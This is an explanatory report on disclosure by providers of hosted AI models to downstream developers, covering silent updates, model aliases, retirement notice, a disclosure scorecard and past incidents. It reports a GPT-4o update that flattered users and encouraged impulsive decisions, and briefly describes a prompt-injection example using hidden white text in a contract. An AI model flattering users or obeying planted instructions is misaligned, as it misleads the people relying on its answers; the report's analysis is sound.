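# Should providers of closed AI models disclose security, privacy and quality information to the firms that build on them?

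## Hosted models and what the firms that use them cannot see

A closed AI model is one whose developer sells access to it without releasing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A customer's software sends text over the internet to an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program calls another, and receives text in return. The model runs on machines owned by its developer or a cloud company, so the developer can alter it without changing anything the customer owns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their leading models this way.

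Many firms, known as downstream developers, build products on such models and sell them to other organisations. Neither these firms nor their clients can inspect the model. People disagree about what the provider, the company that develops and offers the model, should tell them about updates, security testing and data handling, and about whether the law should require this disclosure.

Few firms could avoid renting access to a hosted model. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that building an advanced model takes data, scarce expertise and computing power that most organisations do not have. Smaller customers get a standard contract they cannot negotiate and pay for each call to the model. A provider with many customers loses little if one leaves, but that customer's product may stop working without the provider.

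In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships between about 9,700 organisations. As they note, public documents omit private deals, so their map cannot show what a given provider has promised a given customer.

### One request, from the law firm and back

A ten-person company might sell a contract-review assistant to a law firm. An associate at the firm uploads a supply agreement and asks which clauses expose the buyer to unlimited liability. The company's software adds to the question a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions on how to review contracts. It may also fetch a few pages from the law firm's library of approved wording, a step called retrieval. Then it sends all of this to an API.

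In this example the API belongs to an inference host, a company that serves other developers' models, as Amazon does through Bedrock and Microsoft does through Azure OpenAI. The host can screen the bundle with its own filter. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Azure filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not, so a model with the same name behaves differently on the two routes. An indemnity clause about violent injury could, in principle, trip the filter on one route and pass on the other.

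The request then reaches the model. Some hosts run the provider's weights on their own machines, while in other arrangements the request goes on to the provider. The answer returns by the same route, through any output filters and the company's formatting, and the associate reads a paragraph about clause 14.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm (client) | Its document, its question, the answer | The question; which product it buys |
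| Contract-review company (downstream developer) | Its own prompt, the pages it retrieved, the text and model name that come back | Its prompt and retrieval; which model and host it uses |
| Inference host | Traffic through its service; its own filters and settings | Filters, numerical precision, the date it stops serving a model |
| Provider | The weights, its own test results, and the traffic it serves itself | The weights; its own prompts, filters and routing; model names; terms of service |

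Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of each party's view the accountability horizon. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom that party deals with, but little beyond that. The provider's view is limited too, and it may not know that its model is used to review supply agreements for a law firm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that knowledge of risks stays with individual members of the chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and that some risks arise only when the parts interact. For example, a provider might make answers shorter by default. Most customers are pleased, but the contract-review company relied on long lists, and its assistant now omits the last two clauses. Neither party could have found this fault by checking only its own work.

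Closed models have one advantage here. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, notes that it may be simpler to say who is accountable when one company does several of these jobs. However, this also leaves everyone else with less visibility and makes control more centralized.

### What lies behind a model's name

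Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes that can happen after a model's release into three layers. The model layer is the weights, which a provider can change through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes them cheaper to run). The system layer is what surrounds the weights when the model answers. It consists of system prompts, filters, retrieval, tools, the limit on computation per answer, and the routing that decides which model variant handles a request. The surface is the chatbot or API through which a user uses the model.

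A change in any layer can alter what the associate reads about clause 14, and a new filter can do so without changing the model's weights. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, give a well-known example from image generation, where OpenAI's and Google's systems added words to users' prompts so that pictures of people would be diverse. They write that a deployed system may have many such filters, which can change rapidly, and conclude that accurate version information has to cover the filters as well as the model.

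The contract-review product adds its own system layer on top of the provider's. When the assistant starts to miss clauses, the ten-person company can check only its own prompt and retrieval. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses in its API responses how it routed a request, and none of the seven that also run a chatbot states which dated version the chatbot uses. A partner at the law firm who tries the provider's chatbot therefore learns little for certain about the model behind the firm's contract tool.

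A model name can refer to a snapshot or an alias, and the two kinds of name look similar. A snapshot is one fixed version, and its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, is meant never to change. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Aliases are convenient because customers get each improvement without editing any code, but last month's test results may describe a model that has since been replaced.

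Calling a snapshot removes that uncertainty, but others remain. Firms have only the provider's word that the model named in a response is the one that produced it. Abraham and Bucknall found no public mechanism for checking that the weights, system prompt and filters in use match the ones the provider tested. Providers also record changes in behaviour less reliably than they announce launches. A model's retirement date can also depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

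### What there is to disclose, and to whom

Downstream developers need quality-assurance information to judge whether their products are likely to keep working. It includes the model's update history, the provider's test results and the exact version tested. Security information covers the attacks the provider tried against the model, the weaknesses that remain, and any breach of the provider's systems. In one such attack, prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, the other side's lawyers could use white text in the supply agreement to instruct the model to describe every clause as standard. Privacy information covers how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, whether it trains on them, and whether one customer's text could leak to another.

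A customer can check some of this itself. It can run old contracts through the model again to check quality, and plant hidden instructions in its own documents to see how the model responds. But testing the model won't show whether the provider kept a copy of the supply agreement. The customer has to take the provider's word for that, and the provider's terms may not settle it. Brown (2023) notes in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that large providers commonly ask permission to improve their products with customers' data. Their terms may describe them as processors, which under data protection law act on a customer's instructions, when they may actually be controllers, which decide how to use the data and have heavier duties.

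Providers might disclose such information to the public, to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and to regulators and the auditors who work alongside them. Tiered disclosure gives each group a different level of detail. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes a case much like the law firm's, in which a bank builds a hiring tool on another company's model. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider publishes a summary and gives the bank documentation about the model, and the two may agree in writing on further disclosure. The bank passes instructions for use to its personnel department, which must be able to explain a decision to a rejected applicant.

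The law firm, like that personnel department, is too far removed from the provider to ask it anything. It can read whatever the provider publishes, but it can learn what the provider tells the ten-person company in confidence only if the agreement lets the company repeat it. A tiered scheme that ignores this last step gets confidential information to the company but not to the people whose contracts are at stake.

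### Where the demand came from

Calls for this kind of disclosure are older than ChatGPT. In August 2018, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM, proposed that suppliers of AI services, including those offered through APIs, publish declarations like those that manufacturers in other industries issue about their products. The declarations would cover performance, safety, security and lineage, and the lineage information should make it possible to determine the exact version in service at any past moment.

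The better-known proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), followed two months later and was presented at a conference in January 2019. It asked developers to release each model with a one- or two-page record of its version, how that version differs from earlier ones, its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. It did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Its two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, both very different from a general-purpose service whose behaviour also depends on prompts, filters and routing.

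By 2023, researchers were studying the AI supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues argued that documents about one stage of a system's life help little when the missing information is about the links between companies. They observed that providers regularly update models, that customers may lack the visibility or capacity to reassess them, and that service agreements let providers change or withdraw a product at will.

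That December, Sallou, Durieux and Panichella (2024) gave a concrete example of the complaint from software-engineering research in *Breaking the Silence*. When a new technique built on a closed model beats last year's, nobody can easily tell whether the technique is better or the model changed. Switching to an open model was expensive. They put the price of running Falcon 180B, an open model they considered comparable to ChatGPT, at $29,495 a month on Amazon's cloud. They asked providers to state versions, to use a naming scheme that separates major revisions from minor updates, and to let users fix the random seed, a setting that makes repeated answers more alike. Whenever the contract-review company rewrites its prompt and its scores go up, it likewise can't easily tell whether the prompt is better or the model changed.

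### Compulsion, contract, audit or self-help

Brown, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants regulators to mandate the disclosure of critical information along the AI supply chain, because small firms near the end of it may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk themselves. Abraham and Bucknall propose specific triggers. A marked shift in capability would require a fresh evaluation, measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a logged notice within a fixed period. They concede that their thresholds are illustrative and that providers might tune their models to the reference tests. *Model Maps* (2026) warns that providers may comply with loosely worded disclosure laws without informing anyone.

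Supporters of a mandate can also point to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which found that a model's popularity explained less than one per cent of the variation in how thoroughly its developer documented it. On this evidence, demand does not lead developers to document their models more thoroughly. But the study covers models that anyone can download, and someone who downloads a model has less leverage over its developer than a customer negotiating a contract has.

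Arnold and colleagues preferred to begin with voluntary disclosure because nobody yet knew which items belonged in a declaration, and they feared that compulsory outside checks on immature requirements might stifle a young industry. They expected buyers to reward suppliers who disclosed, and declarations to become the basis of service level agreements, which are contracts that set the performance a supplier owes. The evidence since then is discouraging but inconclusive. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites an average fall of 17 points between 2024 and 2025 in Stanford's transparency index, which scores developers on 100 indicators. The indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) include carbon emissions, the cost of the model and the developer's organisation chart, none of which would help the ten-person company much. The index also scores only public disclosure,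 so it does not measure what providers tell customers privately.

Disclosure only to regulators or auditors appeals to people who take secrecy seriously. Model developers argue that limited transparency can serve safety, security or privacy, and they defend some details as trade secrets. An official could read a report on an unfixed weakness without revealing it to attackers. The downstream developer would then be assured that someone competent had examined the model, but that person would probably not have tested it for the developer's own use, such as contract review. Such access also needs legal force or an independent intermediary. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that model developers chose which outsiders could examine their models, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had failed to get access before release despite the companies' voluntary commitments.

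Buyers can still test the model themselves, which needs no new law and draws on their knowledge of the task. This takes some care because a model's answers can vary. Sallou and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times, on different days, to write tests for the same piece of code. The tests exercised 70 per cent of the code's branches on average, but the middle half of the results spanned 27.5 percentage points, so a single trial would have been unreliable. The researchers advise recording the version, the date and the exact prompt each time.

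Contracts can also limit testing. Six of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict benchmarking, either outright or through bans on competing use that could plausibly cover it. Providers are unlikely to enforce these terms against a company that checks its own assistant, but a company that wanted to publish a comparison for other buyers might hesitate. Abraham and Bucknall propose combining mandatory disclosure with legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest non-commercial intent as one condition for that protection, which would probably exclude the contract-review company.

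## How hosted models change and what providers record

A provider can change a model's weights or the system around them, point the model's name at another model, or retire the model. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" when it affects behaviour and the provider does not publicly tie it to a named version and a date. Downstream developers usually protect themselves by pinning, which means calling a fixed snapshot instead of an alias, but pinning prevents only some of these changes.

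### What a pinned snapshot protects

Pinning a model version works best against changes from further training. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and that an updated model gets a new name. But customers can't tell from a name alone whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date and refers to one fixed model, but the older claude-sonnet-4-5, also undated, was an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version.

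A provider can change the model behind a name even when that name includes a version number. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company replaced the preview model behind the name deepseek-v4-flash on 31 July 2026. The new model had the same size and architecture, but DeepSeek had repeated the later stages of its training. Customers did not have to edit their code, but the name no longer gave them the model they had tested.

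Lower precision is harder to classify. Anthropic's promise appears to cover it, since compressing the weights changes them, but a host may run the same model differently. Of the seven hosts Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI stated the precision at which it serves each model. It runs gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, in a compact four-bit format. Groq serves the same weights without stating the precision, so customers cannot tell whether the two hosts run the model in the same form.

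Pinning does not protect against changes to the software around the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that it can change its request router, its safety classifiers (filters that screen requests and answers) and its sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities. It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, and tells customers who notice one under an unchanged model name that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. But a difference that is minor overall can be serious for one customer. If a revised filter blocks one request in ten thousand, few customers will notice, but a law firm whose indemnity clauses it blocks might. Without a dated list of these updates, the contract-review company can only suspect that one caused a difference it sees.

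Providers can also change how much computation a model uses for each answer. OpenAI tunes the thinking time of each model in ChatGPT separately and has told users that it will keep adjusting these settings. This concerns the chatbot, but it is another reason why a partner's experiment in ChatGPT is a poor guide to how the firm's contract tool will behave.

### Names that moved to another model

DeepSeek's log of the releases behind deepseek-chat shows in detail how an alias drifts away from the model a customer first tested.

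| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Better instruction-following; more reliable output in JSON, a format that software can read |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Higher coding, mathematics and reasoning scores |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | A merger of the chat and coding models |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Higher mathematics and coding scores |
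| 26 December 2024 | V3 | An upgrade, without test results |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Higher reasoning scores; a new Chinese writing style |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with thinking and non-thinking modes |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | An upgrade, without test results |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | An upgrade, without test results |

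A new model arrived about every two months on average, but at uneven intervals. V3 replaced its predecessor after sixteen days, and V3.2-Exp replaced V3.1-Terminus after seven. A company that tested its product in mid-September 2025 was two releases behind by the end of the month. None of the ten entries lists a task on which the new model did worse. Customers should not assume from this that nothing got worse, although that is possible.

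In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name deepseek-chat at an eleventh model, V4-Flash with thinking turned off, and set 24 July as the name's last day. Customers who switched to deepseek-v4-flash got a retrained model a week after that date. On 10 September DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, the third model under that name in less than five months.

Even a model name that includes a date can be redirected to a different model. Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to paying customers on 4 April 2025. On 6 May it released a newer preview, 05-06, and pointed the older name at it. In the announcement, as reproduced by 9to5Google, Google told developers that "no action is required to use the improved model", but some of them wanted the old one. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer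 described requesting 03-25, receiving a response labelled 05-06, and spending hours looking for the fault in their own code. On 26 June Google redirected both names to the stable gemini-2.5-pro. In another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a customer complained that the answers had become less detailed and less accurate, and learned of the redirection from a reply.

The change in May was not a silent update under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because Google published it with a version and a date, and the API response named the model that had answered. A company that recorded the model name in every response would have caught the change. Despite the disclosure, no one could keep using the older model, although the date in its name had suggested that they could.

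One participant in the first thread reported that a later preview, 06-05, did worse than its predecessor on legal reasoning and academic summaries, although it had scored higher on benchmarks. The participant said its summaries omitted facts that trigger legal liability. This is one person's impression, without published tests, but a contract-review company has good reason to worry about such omissions, and a general benchmark could easily miss them.

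Previews are provisional by design, but even a stable model can be replaced within weeks. Google advises most production applications to use a specific stable model and says these "usually don't change". Yet it released gemini-3.7-flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026, then deprecated it eight weeks later, on 8 October, and began routing requests to gemini-3.8-flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning, though Google may have emailed customers.

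Owners of older products were similarly surprised. On 18 September Google told developers that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain in service until further notice. Google gave that notice on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notes. Since 1 December, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, a model from a different product line. The two models also accept different settings, so some customers had to change their code as well as retest their products.

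Other services return an error when a customer calls a retired model, as Google's cloud platform typically does. An error takes the contract-review assistant offline, and the company finds out at once. Rerouting keeps the assistant running, but on a model the company may never have tested on contracts, and the company may not notice a problem until a clause is missing. For a tool that lawyers rely on, the error is probably safer, provided the company had enough notice.

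### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google gives at least two weeks for previews, and emails customers two weeks before it moves an alias that contains the word "latest". It typically publishes a retirement date when it releases a stable model on its cloud platform. In Google's 2025 list, gemini-2.5-pro had a retirement date exactly one year after its release.

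Providers have sometimes given less notice than they promised. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list cites neither for these models. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several Google customers reported that the model was returning errors before the October 2026 date they had planned around, and one described their application as completely offline.

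Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period, though recently only just. It gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but only 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026, and it is giving 60 for Claude Opus 4.5. In that time the contract-review company has to test the replacement on old contracts, rewrite its prompts where the results have changed, and perhaps get the law firm's approval. A larger company could give this work to a dedicated team, but at a ten-person firm it falls to the people who would otherwise be building the next feature.

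The notice may not reach a company that uses a cloud host. Anthropic emails customers who use its own API, but it advises customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply rather than rely on an email. Amazon Bedrock sets its own dates, and the version of Claude that Google manages also has separate dates. Cohere, a Canadian provider, retired one of its models from its own API in September 2025, but Bedrock kept serving it for another eleven months. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice explaining the difference. Dates can also differ between one company's services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer pointed out that Google listed a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on its cloud platform and no date for the same model on its developer API.

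OpenAI addresses part of this problem through its API, which reports a shutdown date for each model that has one. The contract-review company's software could check for that date every night, so no one would need to read a web page or notice an email.

Providers retire controls as well as models. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which governs how much a model's answers vary, from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. A company that had set the temperature to zero to make its contract reviews more consistent will get an error if it moves to that version without removing the setting from its code. Pinning the model does not prevent this error, so the company also has to track which API version it calls.

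### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall built their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, to measure how well providers disclose changes after release. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven inference hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

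The scorecard has 29 questions for providers and four separate ones for hosts. The provider questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement, the link between safety tests and served models, settings that make answers repeatable, and whether outsiders can monitor the service. One rater answered every question from public documents and ordinary API access, using scoring rules the researchers had fixed beforehand. The rater backed each score with a source and a quoted passage, for a total of more than 270 evidence entries. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores and whether the rater had treated similar cases alike. Where all nine providers scored zero, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

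The audit makes unsupported scores less likely, but it does not show whether a second rater working alone would have reached the same answers. Abraham and Bucknall leave that test to future work.

Providers averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4 per cent. OpenAI had the most points, 23. Cohere had the highest percentage, 62.9, because it has no comparable chatbot and the two chatbot questions did not apply to it. Meta came last with 8 points, but its API was behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria for hosts, and Fireworks AI met two.

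These totals combine very different things. A company could earn points for a retirement policy that gives customers no information about changes in behaviour, so the individual counts are more informative.

| Practice | Providers, of nine |
|---|---|
| Use version or date identifiers in the API | 9 |
| Keep a public changelog | 8 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compare the safety of successive versions | 6 |
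| Document a name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Document behaviour changes by version | 4 |
| State which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 |
| Offer a changelog that software can read | 2 |
| Name the tested model by a fixed API name | 1, in part |
| Let outsiders tie the served model to its evaluation | 0 |
| Link usage policies to particular versions | 0 |

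Most providers do not document behaviour changes. Abraham and Bucknall write that four do, but they credit only three in their own scoring of that question.

Providers could close some of these gaps with little effort. In 2025, Google's cloud documentation used a four-row table to list the snapshot each alias referred to. For example, gemini-2.0-flash referred to gemini-2.0-flash-001. A company testing its product could record the snapshot's name with the results and know later whether they still applied.

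The last rows of the table concern the chain of custody, a link that outsiders can check between the model a provider tested and the model it now serves. For a complete chain, Abraham and Bucknall required that the evaluation name the exact model, that customers be able to call that model, and that the provider describe its method well enough for others to repeat the tests. They found no complete chain at any of the nine providers.

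OpenAI published a forty-page system card for GPT-5 with safety scores for several variants, under names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers use dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not connect the two sets of names, so an auditor cannot tell which dated snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, so the auditor also cannot tell which revision of them applied to the model OpenAI tested. After gpt-5-2025-08-07 shuts down on 11 December 2026, outsiders will no longer be able to run the tests on it through the standard API.

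Anthropic comes closest to fully linking its published test results to the model it serves. It ran the evaluations in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name in the API. However, some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores do not describe the model customers use. Customers also have to trust Anthropic's statement that the model it serves is the one it tested.

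The contract-review company can learn little about its own task from safety scores, and it can run its own tests on contracts. But the law firm may ask whether anyone has tested the model against prompt injection. The company can send the system card, but it usually can't show that the card describes the snapshot it uses. A provider could largely fix this by printing the snapshot's name in the card. Proving that the served model matches the named snapshot is harder, though not impossible, since Replicate already labels each version with a code computed from its contents.

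### Three triggers for disclosure

AI rules often require disclosure after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall designed their three triggers to replace these terms.

The capability trigger requires a fresh evaluation when a change moves the model's benchmark results past a threshold, significantly alters what it refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a dangerous new capability. The drift trigger requires updated documentation when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The shift might appear in a statistical comparison of the answers' meaning or in how often the model follows a required output format. The component trigger requires a log entry when any part of the system around the weights changes, including the tokenizer (the software that splits text into units for the model).

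Suppose a provider shortens its model's default answers by editing a system prompt. The provider has to log the edit even if no test detects a difference. If answers to the fixed prompts become noticeably shorter, it also has to update its documentation. It has to repeat its safety evaluation only if the model's abilities or refusals change too.

Providers could object that they change their systems constantly. This objection applies most to the component trigger, which has no minimum size, so a provider that adjusts a filter every day would have to log a change every day. Abraham and Bucknall concede that their proposal would raise costs, expose providers to more audits and reduce their flexibility, but they reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes. The comparison is loose, since a drug's formula does not change from one day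 to the next. Providers' existing records are better evidence. DeepSeek logs each replacement of a model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* tags its dated entries with the models and API endpoints they affect. But these entries mostly concern releases and features, so they do not show what it would cost to log every filter edit, although a provider presumably needs some internal record of such edits to diagnose its own faults.

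Frequent notices could go unread, since nobody at a ten-person company will read hundreds of log entries about filters. The provider could email customers only when a change crosses the drift threshold or affects a name they use, and put everything else in a feed that their software can search when something goes wrong. If the assistant began to omit clauses on a Tuesday, an entry for Monday night might save the company several days of searching through its own code.

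A provider should be cautious about deciding for its customers which changes are too small to log. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a developer told Google that their system uses the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor changes in the model's tendencies put the whole system at risk. A provider that looks only at an average over thousands of general prompts could miss a large change in how a model reads contracts.

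Providers could also game the thresholds by tuning their models to the reference tests. Abraham and Bucknall suggest making this harder by changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that neither would eliminate the problem. A provider could instead split a large change into small ones that each stay below the threshold. Measuring drift from the snapshot's original release, rather than from the previous week, would prevent this, but the proposal does not specify a baseline.

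The component trigger is harder to game with test scores, because it depends only on whether a component such as a filter changed. But outsiders cannot tell when a provider has left a change out of the log. They can check for drift by sending the same prompts again, where the provider's terms allow it. The two triggers work better together, because customers who find drift without a matching log entry can ask the provider a specific question. These two also matter most for the contract-review company. The capability trigger mainly serves regulators, who need to know when an old safety evaluation no longer applies.

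### A changelog entry for the contract-review company

A useful entry would let the company decide within a few minutes whether to retest its product. The example below uses invented names and figures. It describes a new model that gives shorter answers by default.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published | 31 August 2026 |
| Takes effect | 14 September 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Names affected | The alias example-large, on our own API. Cloud hosts set their own dates. |
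| Change | The alias will point to example-large-0914 instead of example-large-0601. Default answers will be shorter. |
| What may get worse | Long lists may be incomplete unless the prompt asks for every item. |
| Measured effect | On our document-extraction test, the model found 91% of the required items, down from 96%. Refusals did not change measurably. |
| Safety evaluation | We repeated it on example-large-0914. The new system card gives that name. |
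| How to keep the old behaviour | Call example-large-0601, which we will serve until at least 14 March 2027. |
| Other components | No change to filters, routing or numerical precision. |

Most of these fields have precedents. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates and replacements, and DeepSeek names the model behind an alias. The field for what may get worse is unusual, but Google has given this kind of warning. When it announced that it would route gemini-4-argon to gemini-4-carbon from 15 December 2026, it warned developers, according to Releasebot's copy of the notice, that the new model can use more computation on complex tasks, which could raise their costs and slow down responses. It advised them to check their time limits before the change.

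An entry about a filter could be shorter. The company would need the date, the names affected, the broad subject of the filter and whether refusals had risen on ordinary business text. It would not need the rules, which could help someone evade the filter. An urgent change might have to take effect before the entry appeared, but the company could still use the entry to explain a refusal the next morning.

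The provider can write either entry without knowing anything about supply agreements. The company knows that a review of liability clauses produces a long list, so it can run its old contracts through example-large-0914 during the two weeks before the switch. If the output leaves out clauses, the company can pin the older snapshot, fix its prompt and tell the law firm what it did.

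## What happened when changes went wrong or unannounced

A provider can warn customers about a change only if it knows about the change and thinks it matters. In each of three well-documented failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, at least one of these conditions was not met. Two of the three happened at Anthropic, but it published long technical accounts of them, and rivals that publish less may have had just as many failures.

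### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

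OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal, a score used in training to favour some answers over others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

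Some expert testers had told OpenAI before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It also said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so one name had covered several different models in under a year.

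OpenAI then promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, whether subtle or not, and to explain the known limitations of each update. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept this promise, because its release notes don't show which updates it left out. The promise also doesn't cover versions, so OpenAI could announce an update without telling users which dated model they are using.

OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that companies calling a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API received the flattering version. But it does show that a provider can badly misjudge the size of a change. OpenAI thought the update was too small to announce, then withdrew it within days. Providers also judge which changes to announce in the filters and routing that API customers depend on. If a similar update reached the contract-review assistant through an alias, an associate who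 typed that an indemnity clause looked fine might get agreement instead of a warning.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped in the software that serves its models. The faults reached API customers, and pinning a model version could not have helped them because the weights stayed the same. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three.

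The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) that Anthropic had not yet launched. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent many more requests to those servers. The misrouted share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. It peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI.

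These averages understate what some customers experienced. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. If the contract-review company had sent 1,000 requests a day, 0.8 per cent would have meant eight misrouted requests, and all eight might have come from one associate's review of one agreement.

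On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some TPU servers, which then occasionally produced text that did not belong in the answer. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but only on Anthropic's own service.

The third fault was the hardest to find. At each step a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a unit of text), then picks at random from the most likely ones. On TPUs, parts of this calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so the most likely token could differ between them, and sometimes that token was dropped from the list. Anthropic had worked around one symptom in December 2024. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault that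 the workaround had been hiding. A fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chip was processing together. The same prompt could work perfectly once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) remarked that complaints about falling model quality often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Willison also noted that Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped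 on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change it had made that day.

Customers learned what had happened in stages. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, shows that the company disclosed a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4.1 on 29 August, the day after it ended. Anthropic took longer to disclose the longer-running Sonnet 4 fault. It opened an incident in the first week of September and gave the dates in a notice on 9 September, 35 days after the misrouting began. It published the full postmortem on 17 September.

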